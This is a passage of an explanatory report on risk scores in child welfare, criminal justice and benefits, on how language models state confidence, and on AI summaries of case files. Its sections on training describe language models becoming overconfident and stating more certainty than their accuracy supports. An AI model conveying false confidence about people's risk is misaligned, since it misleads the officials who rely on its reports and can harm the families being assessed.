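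They also checked whether decisions became more accurate. Each figure is a share of all reports in that group about neglect and similar problems.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child placed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child placed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
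| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of apparent error became less common for both groups. For Black families, part of the improvement in the first row may only reflect the fall in removals, because fewer dismissed reports can end in a placement when courts place fewer children. Removals did not fall for white families, so this cannot explain their improvement.

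After the tool was introduced, more of the reports with the highest scores led to an investigation without a placement, but fewer led to an investigation in which nobody confirmed an allegation. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that an investigation can help a family even if it doesn't lead to a placement, for instance by arranging services at home. That is plausible, but neither measure shows how often investigations help in this way.

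Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the Allegheny tool under contract and still work with the county, so an independent replication would be useful. But critics who expect the tool to widen racial gaps have to explain why both gaps narrowed. Any hotline tool can also have only a limited effect on racial gaps in foster care. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan, where Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for maltreatment, and call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that gap.

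### Whether more placements are a success

Northampton County, Pennsylvania, uses the score at a later and more consequential step. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial there with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors of investigations saw a risk score beside the usual case records for some children and not for others. When supervisors saw the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were also fewer repeat reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

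This is the clearest evidence that scores can cause removals, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is harder to say whether those removals were good for the children. Fewer later reports do not show that they were, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people were reporting. Suppose there are 100 high-risk children and, without a score, supervisors have 30 of them placed in foster care. If people later report half of the other 70, there are 35 new reports. If supervisors with the score have 40 placed, and people report half of the other 60, there are 30. Reports fall by five even if none of the ten extra children was in any danger at home.

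As with cash bail, the effect on a child depends on what would have happened otherwise. Some of the extra children removed would have been abused at home and are safer in care. Others would have been safe at home, with or without the services, and have been separated from their parents unnecessarily. Research on borderline removals has found harm in Illinois, but placements in Michigan may have been less damaging or even beneficial, so the effect may also depend on the state's foster care. Following the Northampton children through hospital, school and death records, including during their years in care, would help show whether removal harmed or helped them.

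If supervisors remove more children because their scores are high, the scores will look more accurate, and retraining the model on those cases will reinforce its predictions. Allegheny County largely avoids this by hiding the score from everyone who decides on removals, though the scores still affect which families come to their attention.

Evidence from a natural experiment in another western county is less clear. Haim and Vaithianathan report that, because of technical limits, teams there could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Having the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but it did not increase investigations of high-risk families.

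Where teams used the tool, about 16 of 4,424 children (0.36%) were removed within 75 days, compared with about 10 of 7,819 (0.13%) elsewhere. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the higher rate may reflect better targeting of the most serious cases. The comparison cannot support either this explanation or the opposite one, that the tool caused needless removals, because teams chose whether to use the tool and morning and afternoon cases differed. Two of the paper's tables also show opposite results for whether people were more or less likely to report children again when teams used the tool. For the period before the tool was introduced, the county's records did not reliably show which meetings took place in the morning, which weakens the before-and-after comparison.

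They found that teams were more likely to investigate when a child's risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red than when it was just below that level. The screen coloured the risk categories from green to red, and most of the other colour changes had no such effect. This fits what happened in Douglas County, where caseworkers paid attention mainly to extreme scores.

### What parents and critics object to

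New York City also uses AI in child protection, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). Project Milk Carton reports that one of the city's models has 279 variables and that families, their lawyers and even caseworkers are never told it exists.

Secrecy is a stronger objection than the number of variables, since Douglas County's tool has 460. A mother is the person most likely to notice that the agency has attached another woman's record to her file, but she cannot correct a score she has never heard of. Keeping the score from caseworkers is easier to justify, because they cannot anchor on what they don't see. But somebody in the agency acts on the score, and that person needs access to the original records and experience of judging cases without a score, which made Allegheny's screeners good at catching errors.

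Critics also object that the inputs measure poverty, disability and past surveillance. Allegheny County's model uses records of public welfare, jail and publicly recorded mental health care. Private therapy leaves no such record, so two equally troubled families can get different scores. Fogliato and colleagues found that, among families who met the criterion for the high-risk label, screeners were no more likely to investigate those from poor neighbourhoods. That finding is reassuring about the screeners but doesn't address the objection about which families get high scores. A federal inquiry into whether the Allegheny tool discriminates against disabled people began in 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026.

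Another objection is that a model that predicts placement doesn't account for what happens to the child afterward. Defector reports that Davene Roseborough grew up in a series of foster homes. Some had locks on the refrigerators, and in one she got no dinner if she came home after 6 p.m. A count of later reports about her parents would also miss what happened to her in those homes.

In 2026 the US government offered $6 million for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare, in up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000. An agency that receives a grant could randomly choose the cases in which staff see a score, as the Colorado and Northampton researchers did. It could also count the children it places in care and interview them.

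## When a language model states its own confidence

A caseworker whose agency has no risk tool can still paste her notes into a chatbot and ask how likely a child is to come to harm. If it answers "80%", the number looks just like a risk score, but nobody fitted it to the outcomes of families known to the agency, so nobody knows how many children in 100 with that figure come to harm. By contrast, researchers fitted OxRec's weights to what real prisoners did after release and later checked its percentages in other countries.

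OxRec also gives the same percentage whenever an officer enters the same thirteen answers. A language model's percentage can change with the wording of the question or the order of the notes, and sometimes when the same input is entered again.

Readers may not know what the 80% refers to. It is usually the model's confidence in its answer, not the probability of the event. It could be the model's confidence that Ruben's risk of violence is "medium", which on OxRec's scale means a chance between 10% and 30%. A reader who took the 80% as his chance of violence would more than triple the actual estimate of 24%.

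### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the raw values are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the model's confidence in A is 0.40/0.80, or 50%. For open-ended questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Chatbot users normally don't see these numbers.

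The second way is to ask the model for a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is only more text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. That is a good reason to distrust an untested percentage, but some recent models' percentages do contain some information.

The third way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten recommend an investigation, the agreement is 80%. This measures how stable the answer is. If the case notes omit that a violent father has moved back in, all ten replies may give the same wrong answer.

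Researchers test all three with questions whose answers they already know. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which is 9 points here. The AUC measures whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

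A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Green and Chen used it as the penalty in their formula for paying participants. On yes-or-no questions, someone who tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. A model that is right 70% of the time but always reports 99% scores 0.29, which is worse than the coin-tosser. If it reported 70% instead, it would score 0.21 with the same answers.

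Someone must collect past cases with known outcomes before any of these tests can be applied to the caseworker's question. A model's calibration on trivia or exam questions is poor evidence of its calibration on questions about families.

### Why training can make a model too sure

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The scoring rule for this stage rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies. If token A follows in 60% of similar passages and token B in 40%, the model scores best by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

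Developers then train the model to produce answers that people prefer, which changes the incentive. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%, and raters reward right answers. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% is right in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). One that always answers A is right in 60%, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Its repeated answers then almost always agree, although A still has only a 60% chance of being right. This happens even if the raters judge every answer correctly. If they also prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns a confident tone too.

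OpenAI reported the effect in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The model's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 before this later training to 0.074 after it, an increase of roughly seven percentage points.

Developers can also train for honest percentages by using the Brier score as a penalty. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states s, the expected penalty is

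$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$$

which is smallest when s equals p. At a true chance of 60%, stating 60% costs 0.24 and stating 90% costs 0.33.

Researchers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards with temperature scaling. This divides the model's log scores by a constant, T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1, so 95% confidence becomes 81%. Like OxRec's recalibration, temperature scaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged and requires known outcomes from the population in question. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* also warns that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the questions differ from those in the test.

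### How well calibrated recent models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they are still overconfident on average. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy most on hard tasks, while they were underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before they answer gave more nuanced estimates.

The effect of difficulty matters here because predicting what a particular person will do is hard. Even tools built for the purpose reach an AUC of only about 0.7. If Moore's result carries over, the percentages a model gives about people will be among its least reliable, but the size of the error would have to be measured.

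Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem of unreliable stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored them with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states calibrated confidence.

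Stated percentages can still be informative on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. The AUC of its probabilities was 0.714, similar to OxRec's. This is more impressive than it looks, because the model had already left out the problems it rated as unlikely, which left a narrower range that was harder to rank.

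But the model was forecasting its own success at mathematics, where a proof eventually settles the question. Its AUC also doesn't justify assuming that a chatbot that states 80% confidence in a prediction about a mother would be right about 80 in 100 such families.

### What readers take from the wording

Officials mostly see prose, so they have to infer a model's confidence from how it writes. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this by showing 301 Americans 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asking them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models are old, but the comparison between model and reader is still useful.

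| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their normal explanations did not convey this information. Readers of those explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

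In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the model's answers. Readers were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". Longer answers also raised their confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest answers, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help readers spot errors. Across the three models, the AUC of readers' estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest answers.

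Matching the words to the model's real confidence improved both the calibration and the discrimination of readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which a hedged answer went with low confidence and a firm one with high confidence. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%, which suggests that knowing an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who have no better one.

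A caseworker who has visited the family is better able to judge a model's text than a layperson facing a physics question, because she may know something that contradicts it, as Allegheny County's screeners did when their tool showed wrong scores. The effect of length is more worrying for her, because reports about families are long and a model can easily make them longer.

### Summaries that lose the doubt

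A summary can mislead even if it contains no numbers. If a file says that a teacher saw a bruise and was unsure what caused it, a summary can reduce this to "bruising reported by school" or leave it out. Either way, the next reader will not know that the teacher was unsure.

Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. It had almost 110,000 people on its lists and added 6,431 in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), which also mentions trials of a tool to summarise referrals. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for that tool. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

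The tool reads the evidence in each referral that arrives through the online portal and writes a summary with citations. The summary is attached when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers sort roughly 1,200 cases a month, which is three or four each per working day. They make all decisions, and the record requires them to review the source material. The record also lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk.

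The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases, then on about 140 real ones. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if the tool's summaries of those 140 cases had missed nothing important, the true rate of serious omissions could plausibly be as high as 2%, or about 25 cases a month.

Automated checks test whether each statement in a summary follows from the passages that the software retrieved but, as Illingworth points out, not whether it retrieved the right passages. A summary that misses a crucial page can pass every check, with all its citations correct. The rules require caseworkers to read the pages, so he goes too far when he concludes that the service has decided the pages are not worth a person's time. The DBS could measure whether caseworkers have time to follow the rule, for example by removing a serious fact from some summaries in a training exercise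 and counting how many caseworkers find it in the file.

The safeguards also differ between the two kinds of mistake. Someone the DBS intends to bar receives the information against them and has eight weeks to respond. There is no such step when an omission leads a caseworker to close a case at triage.

The Home Office checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews and 45 of them (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures were serious. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary.

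Social workers use similar software to write up their conversations. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found such tools in 85 local authorities. The same publication mentions official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. A later assessor may count an invented warning like this as evidence or enter it into a risk tool.

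The institute's study drew on 39 social workers in 17 councils, so it cannot show how often this happens. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that many of them welcomed the time the tools saved. The institute's Imogen Parker argues for both using and regulating the tools in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). She says they could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences.

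The best-documented case comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The case involved a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), the court report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents, who had provided "age-appropriate toys".

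The worker's manager signed the report and it went to the court. About a week later, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment, and the department replaced the report. The court had already removed the child under interim orders, and the mistake did not change the outcome. The text contained no percentage that anyone could have questioned, but OVIC found that it played down the risk to the child.

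A more capable model would probably not make this mistake. But the worker had used ChatGPT partly to make the writing look more professional, and polished writing makes any remaining mistake harder to notice. The department also found signs of ChatGPT use, though not confirmation, in 100 cases from the worker's wider unit in one year. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

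### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take particular care where a mistake could have serious consequences. The models may express their uncertainty as a percentage if the user asks. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Moore's results suggest that commercial models do not yet meet that standard.

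Customers must follow separate usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as law enforcement, migration and essential government services. It also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to decide parole or sentencing.

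Requiring human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Victorian report's human author and the manager who signed it both missed the error about the doll.

### One question about a parent

Suppose an official pastes notes about a four-year-old boy into a language model and asks how likely his mother is to harm him. A neighbour heard shouting on two evenings. The boy got a bruise on his shin on a Tuesday, and his mother says he fell. His grandmother looks after him on Tuesdays. A report two years ago led to no findings.

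A model could answer "about 70%". This answer leaves the harm and the period undefined, and the official cannot check it. It is also implausible, because it exceeds the placement rate even among the highest-scoring children in Allegheny County. The figure may still anchor the official's judgement.

The model could instead refuse to discuss the case. That avoids giving a false number, but the official still has to decide whether to visit, and she gets no help with the notes. She may rephrase the question until she gets a percentage.

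A better answer would be something like this:

> I can't give you a meaningful percentage, because nobody has tested my estimates against what happened to families like this one. According to the notes, a neighbour heard shouting on two evenings, and the mother says the boy's bruise came from a fall. The bruise dates from a Tuesday, when he is with his grandmother, so it would help to ask her what she saw. The notes don't record whether a doctor has examined him, whether anyone has spoken to him alone, or who else lives in the home. If he may be in danger now, your emergency procedure comes first.

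The official can check every factual statement in this answer against the notes, and the answer gives her a next step. It states the lack of validation first because readers tend to trust longer answers more, and a caveat at the end of a page might not undo that trust. Like any summary, it can still go wrong by leaving out a fact. It would also fail if it replaced the percentage with a phrase such as "a deeply worrying pattern", which implies a high probability and is even harder to test than a number.

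The official's own guess may not have been validated either, and the model's could be better. Her agency could find out by giving the model the notes from several thousand closed cases, cut off at the date of the original decision, and comparing its percentages with what happened next. If the percentages matched how often the predicted outcome occurred, the agency would have a validated score for that model, that wording of the question and that population. It would have to repeat the test whenever any of the three changed.

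## How to report a score and its uncertainty

A score can be well validated and still mislead the official who reads it. If Ruben's report contains only "24%, medium", the reader has to guess what the 24% refers to and whether it is a lot. To weigh a score, a reader needs to know:

- What event the score predicts, and over what period. A 7% risk of breast cancer is high over five years and low over a lifetime, as *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* points out.
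- The base rate, which for violence among released Dutch prisoners is 16%.
- How many of 100 people with the same score had the event, and how many did not.
- How often the flag is right, if the report contains one.
- Where and when researchers last compared the tool's scores with what happened.
- Which people the score is less reliable for. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, Dutch probation officers did not learn enough about OxRec to judge this.
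- What the tool leaves out, such as severe mental illness in the Dutch version of OxRec.

If space is short, the rate among similar people should be the last item cut. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* describes an experiment in which 155 former jurors predicted the most violence when the report left out this rate and gave only a category, such as "medium risk", or a list of the help the defendant needed.

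### What people take "high risk" to mean

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked 309 American juvenile judges and probation staff about an invented 15-year-old boy facing his first charge, for simple assault. Each learned that a risk tool had rated the boy low, moderate, high or very high risk, then estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year.

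| Rating | Lowest estimate | Average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| Moderate | 5% | 37% | 80% |
| High | 0% | 51% | 81% |
| Very high | 30% | 55% | 91% |

These differences matter because staff based their decisions on their own estimate of the boy's chance of reoffending. The rating had no direct effect on whether they would remove him from home after he failed a drug test, but for every ten percentage points they added to their estimate, their stated likelihood of removing him rose by about two points. Two officers could therefore treat the same boy differently without realising that they had interpreted the word used for his rating in different ways.

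Many people did not remember the rating. McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 participants who failed simple questions about the boy, and 123 of these failed the question about his risk level. That is nearly a quarter of everyone who took part. Some of them may have confused "high" with "very high", and people probably pay less attention to an unpaid online survey than to a real case.

One remedy is to define the words. In reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, "unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 33%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), which tests these phrases against numbers, notes that people interpret such phrases very differently. *Improving Our Risk Communication* proposes standard risk levels for a recidivism tool. Shared levels would at least stop a 24% chance from being "high" on one Dutch form and "low" on another. But similar tools do not always put the same person in the same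 category, according to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*. A definition also helps only readers who know it. On the STATIC-99R, "low-moderate" covers chances from 7.8% to 9.7%, which hardly anyone would guess, so the range should appear beside the word.

Another remedy is to print the percentage and drop the label. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* reports that 11 clinicians, 73% of those interviewed about a suicide risk tool, preferred percentages to labels, though the clinicians also wanted guidance on interpreting them. An experiment described in *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* shows why such guidance is needed. Laypeople read about a man with either a low or a high STATIC-99R score. They rated the high scorer as more dangerous when they saw a label, but rated the two men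 about the same when they saw a reoffending rate or a relative risk. Readers may not know what to make of a number without a point of comparison, and the base rate is the obvious comparison to add.

### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single starting group, like the 10,000 defendants used earlier to work out how often a violence flag is right. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a study in which 24 experienced doctors were given three percentages about bowel cancer screening: 0.3% of people have the cancer, the test detects 50% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. The doctors' estimates of the chance that a patient with a positive result had cancer ranged from 1% to 99%.

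The same facts are easier to use as counts. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. Of the 9,970 without it, 299 also test positive. So 15 of the 314 people who test positive have the cancer, or about 5%. When another 24 doctors were given the counts, 16 got the right answer.

Other groups improved too, but from a lower level:

- Managers solved 19.7% of such problems with percentages and 38.8% with natural frequencies (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*).
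- With prenatal tests, almost nobody found the answer from percentages and almost 30% did from frequencies. Participants rated the two versions equally useful, so asking readers whether a format helps them is a poor way to find out (*Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*).

*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* reports an average success rate of only 24% with natural frequencies. But these experiments gave people the underlying figures and asked them to do the calculation, which a court or benefit agency can do for them. A judge who reads that 11 of 100 flagged defendants were arrested for a violent offence does not need the hit rate or the false positive rate. Natural frequencies are most useful for explaining to a sceptical reader why a tool with a 10% false positive rate is usually wrong when it flags someone.

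Frequencies can also make a person seem more dangerous. *Maximizers’ Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* summarises a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged a patient more dangerous when they read "10 out of 100" than when they read "10%". Readers may picture the ten violent patients and forget the other ninety. The wording of a percentage can have a similar effect. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which "26% likely to be violent" led to more decisions to commit a person than "74% likely to be nonviolent". The fairest choice is to print both numbers, as in "11 had a violent arrest and 89 did not".

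Counts also become harder to use when a second check follows the first, as when HMRC searches payroll records after a travel match. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, therefore tried odds and likelihood ratios instead. With odds, each new piece of evidence takes only one more multiplication if the checks can be treated as independent.

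### Better formats have changed few decisions

Ruback and colleagues ran their experiment for Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which was about to introduce a risk scale. They asked 200 judges, prosecutors, defenders and probation staff to read six real cases and estimate each offender's chance of a new arrest within three years. Participants then saw the offender's score and the rearrest rate for that score, and estimated again. The six formats tested showed the total score alone, with some of the points behind it, or with all of them, and gave the rates in either a graph or a table.

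| Case | Rearrest rate for the score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 64% | 61% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 35% | 31% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 64% | 50% |

Participants clearly preferred full details to a bare score, and ranked graphs above tables. But the amount of detail made no significant difference to their estimates, and using a graph instead of a table made a small difference only for the burglaries. The rate itself affected estimates more than its presentation did, but the effect was still small. In the second drugs case, people who had just seen 26% highlighted in yellow put the risk at 50% on average.

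In the four cases where estimates changed significantly, they moved between 15% and 39% of the way towards the rearrest rate. The lay people in Green and Chen's experiment moved about 61% of the way towards the model's estimate. The Pennsylvania staff may have had good reasons to move less, since they knew each offender's social history, which the scale did not include. They had also just committed to a first estimate. Recording their own view first protects officials against anchoring on a wrong score, but it probably also makes a right score less influential.

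In another experiment, *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 pretrial staff made similar release recommendations whether they read a probability or a frequency, and whether the number described success or failure. These studies could easily have missed small effects. If about 120 people see each format and judge one case each, and they release about half the defendants, an experiment will more often than not miss a change in the release rate smaller than about 13 percentage points.

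Natural frequencies improve calculation, and stating the actual rate seems to reduce exaggerated predictions, but there is little evidence that a better format leads to better decisions. One reason may be that readers overlook less prominent information. The Douglas County caseworkers whom Eiermann and colleagues studied never discussed the placement rate, which appeared on their screen beside a large dial showing the score. Replacing the dial with the placement rate would be easy to try.

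### Confidence displays, ranges and pictures

Showing people a model's confidence can also improve their understanding without improving their decisions. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when confidence was high. Their final answers were no more accurate, because they did not know enough about incomes to do better when the model's confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues later found that matching a language model's wording to its confidence also improved people's understanding but not their decisions.

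A warning that the model is unsure could be more useful to a caseworker who has met the family. But a second percentage, as in "Risk 24%, confidence 85%", would confuse her, because she might wrongly combine the two numbers. It is clearer to give the reason for the doubt, such as "The tool has no school records for this child."

Confidence intervals cause a similar problem. If a report gives "11% (9% to 13%)", many readers will read the range as limits on this defendant's own chance, and no such limits exist. The report can give the counts instead, such as 120 arrests among 1,090 flagged defendants. A statistician can work out the interval from these, and anyone can see that 9 out of 9 is weaker evidence than 120 out of 1,090.

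Prediction sets are a newer way to express doubt. The model lists enough possible answers for the list to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. This works well when there are many possible answers. For example, a bird identification model can output "sparrow or finch", and a person can decide between the two. For violence before trial, there are only two possible answers. If the list has to be right for 90% of people at each level of risk, a defendant with a 9% chance of violent arrest gets "no violent arrest", while one with an 11% chance gets "either". The reader learns less from these lists than from the percentages, and the switch between them at 10% is another threshold.

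An icon display shows 100 small figures and shades the ones who had the outcome, so readers see the 89 who did not as well as the 11 who did. But according to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, the evidence on which kind of picture works best is mixed, so an agency should test a picture before relying on it.

### "Correct approximately 1 in 9 times"

Pollanen proposes a label for any report that shows a violence flag to a judge deciding on detention. The label begins with the statement that the flag does not mean the defendant will be violent. Three points follow: the flag is "correct approximately 1 in 9 times"; courts would detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence; and this 11% rate is well below a "more likely than not" benchmark.

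The label would correct a serious misunderstanding, because a judge who sees only "high violence risk" may well assume that violence is likely. But Pollanen's wording also steers the judge toward underestimating the risk. It omits the rate for unflagged defendants, about 2% in his scenario, so a judge could conclude that the flag is worthless even though flagged defendants are more than five times as likely to have a violent arrest. It also measures the flag against 50%. Pollanen means this only as an analogy, but on an official form it could look like the legal test.

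The form of the numbers is also questionable. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* advises against both the "1 in N" format and the number needed to treat, the medical measure on which Pollanen modelled his number needed to detain. Readers can compare "11 in 100" with "2 in 100" more easily than "1 in 9" with "1 in 50". The number needed to detain belongs in a policy debate, where someone can explain that it assumes detention prevents every offence. The label also leaves out the period and the fact that "violent" means a new arrest.

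A single national figure would often be wrong. Pollanen derives "1 in 9" from a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, but his ranges for these inputs (2% to 5%, and 2 to 6) give results from 4% to 24%. Local results vary even more. In Cook County, 1% of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest, so "1 in 9" would exaggerate the risk elevenfold. In New Mexico the rate was 12.7%, so the label would be nearly right, but only by luck, because a higher base rate than Pollanen assumes offset a weaker flag.

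Courts should therefore print their own rate, but a small court may not have enough cases. If 5 of its 50 flagged defendants had a violent arrest, the 95% interval for the rate would run from 4% to 21%. About 420 flagged defendants would be enough to estimate a rate of 11% to within three percentage points. A small court could pool its records with those of similar courts nearby and name those courts on the form.

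Pollanen also recommends that courts not use "high risk for violence" labels to support high-confidence detention decisions if fewer than 20% of the flags are correct. By the threshold formula, a court that detains people at this 20% threshold treats a missed violent offence as four times as bad as a needless detention. That weighting is defensible, but it does not follow from the statistics, so a legislature or court should choose it openly.

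Judges might also ignore the label when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that the judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive measures. A defence lawyer can at least read out the rate if it is on the same page as the flag.

### Three outputs rewritten

All the figures in these examples are invented. The first output is "Violence flag: YES". A more useful report would be:

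> This flag concerns a new arrest for a violent offence before trial. Of 100 released defendants with the flag, police arrested about 11 for a violent offence, and 89 had no such arrest. Police arrested 2 in 100 of those without the flag for a violent offence, and 3 in 100 of all released defendants. These figures cover the 10,000 defendants whom this county's courts released in 2023 and 2024, including 1,090 with the flag, but not defendants who were detained. The flag is less reliable for people under 21, as 14 of the 200 with a flag (7 in 100) had a violent arrest. The tool uses age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not threats or the alleged victim's account. It does not estimate whether detention or any condition of release would prevent an offence.

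The report puts the outcome first because "violence" could mean anything from a shove to a killing. It gives the rates with and without the flag, so the judge can see that the flag is informative but usually wrong. It does not mention a 50% benchmark or recommend release. The final sentence is included because a judge needs to know what detention would achieve, and a risk score cannot show that.

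The second output is "Fraud risk: HIGH (0.87)". The 0.87 only grades how well two records match, so the new report leaves it out:

> The software selected this claim because an employer reported wages for someone with the claimant's surname and date of birth but a different address. The wages may belong to another person. In 2025, staff completed checks on 2,000 claims with this kind of match. In every 100, they found about 15 overpayments, of which 2 were fraud, and the other 85 had no overpayment. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, they found 5 overpayments in every 100. These figures exclude 200 matched claimants who did not reply. Matches on common surnames are less reliable, and staff found overpayments in 30 of 500 (6 in 100). The next step is to compare the National Insurance numbers. Agency rules do not allow staff to stop a payment because of this match alone.

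The heading no longer includes the word "fraud" because 98 of 100 such claims are not fraudulent. The report gives the reason for the match so that the caseworker can check it. It includes a separate count of people who did not reply, since an agency that treats silence as an error will make its software look better. The last paragraph deliberately steers the official, but it is clearly a rule of the agency and not a finding of the model.

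The third output is "Family score: 20 out of 20", which sounds like the worst possible result:

> Of 100 children with this score, courts placed about 40 outside the home within two years and did not place the other 60. Among all children reported to this county, courts placed 6 in 100. The score predicts a court's decision. It does not measure abuse or take today's report into account. The figures cover 20,000 children from 2022 and 2023, including 1,000 with this score. The county holds more records on families who use public health care, and the score overstates their risk. Of the 300 children from these families who had this score, courts placed 90 (30 in 100). The score is based on reports from 2021, 2022 and 2024 and a brother's placement in 2019. These records need to be checked in case they belong to another family.

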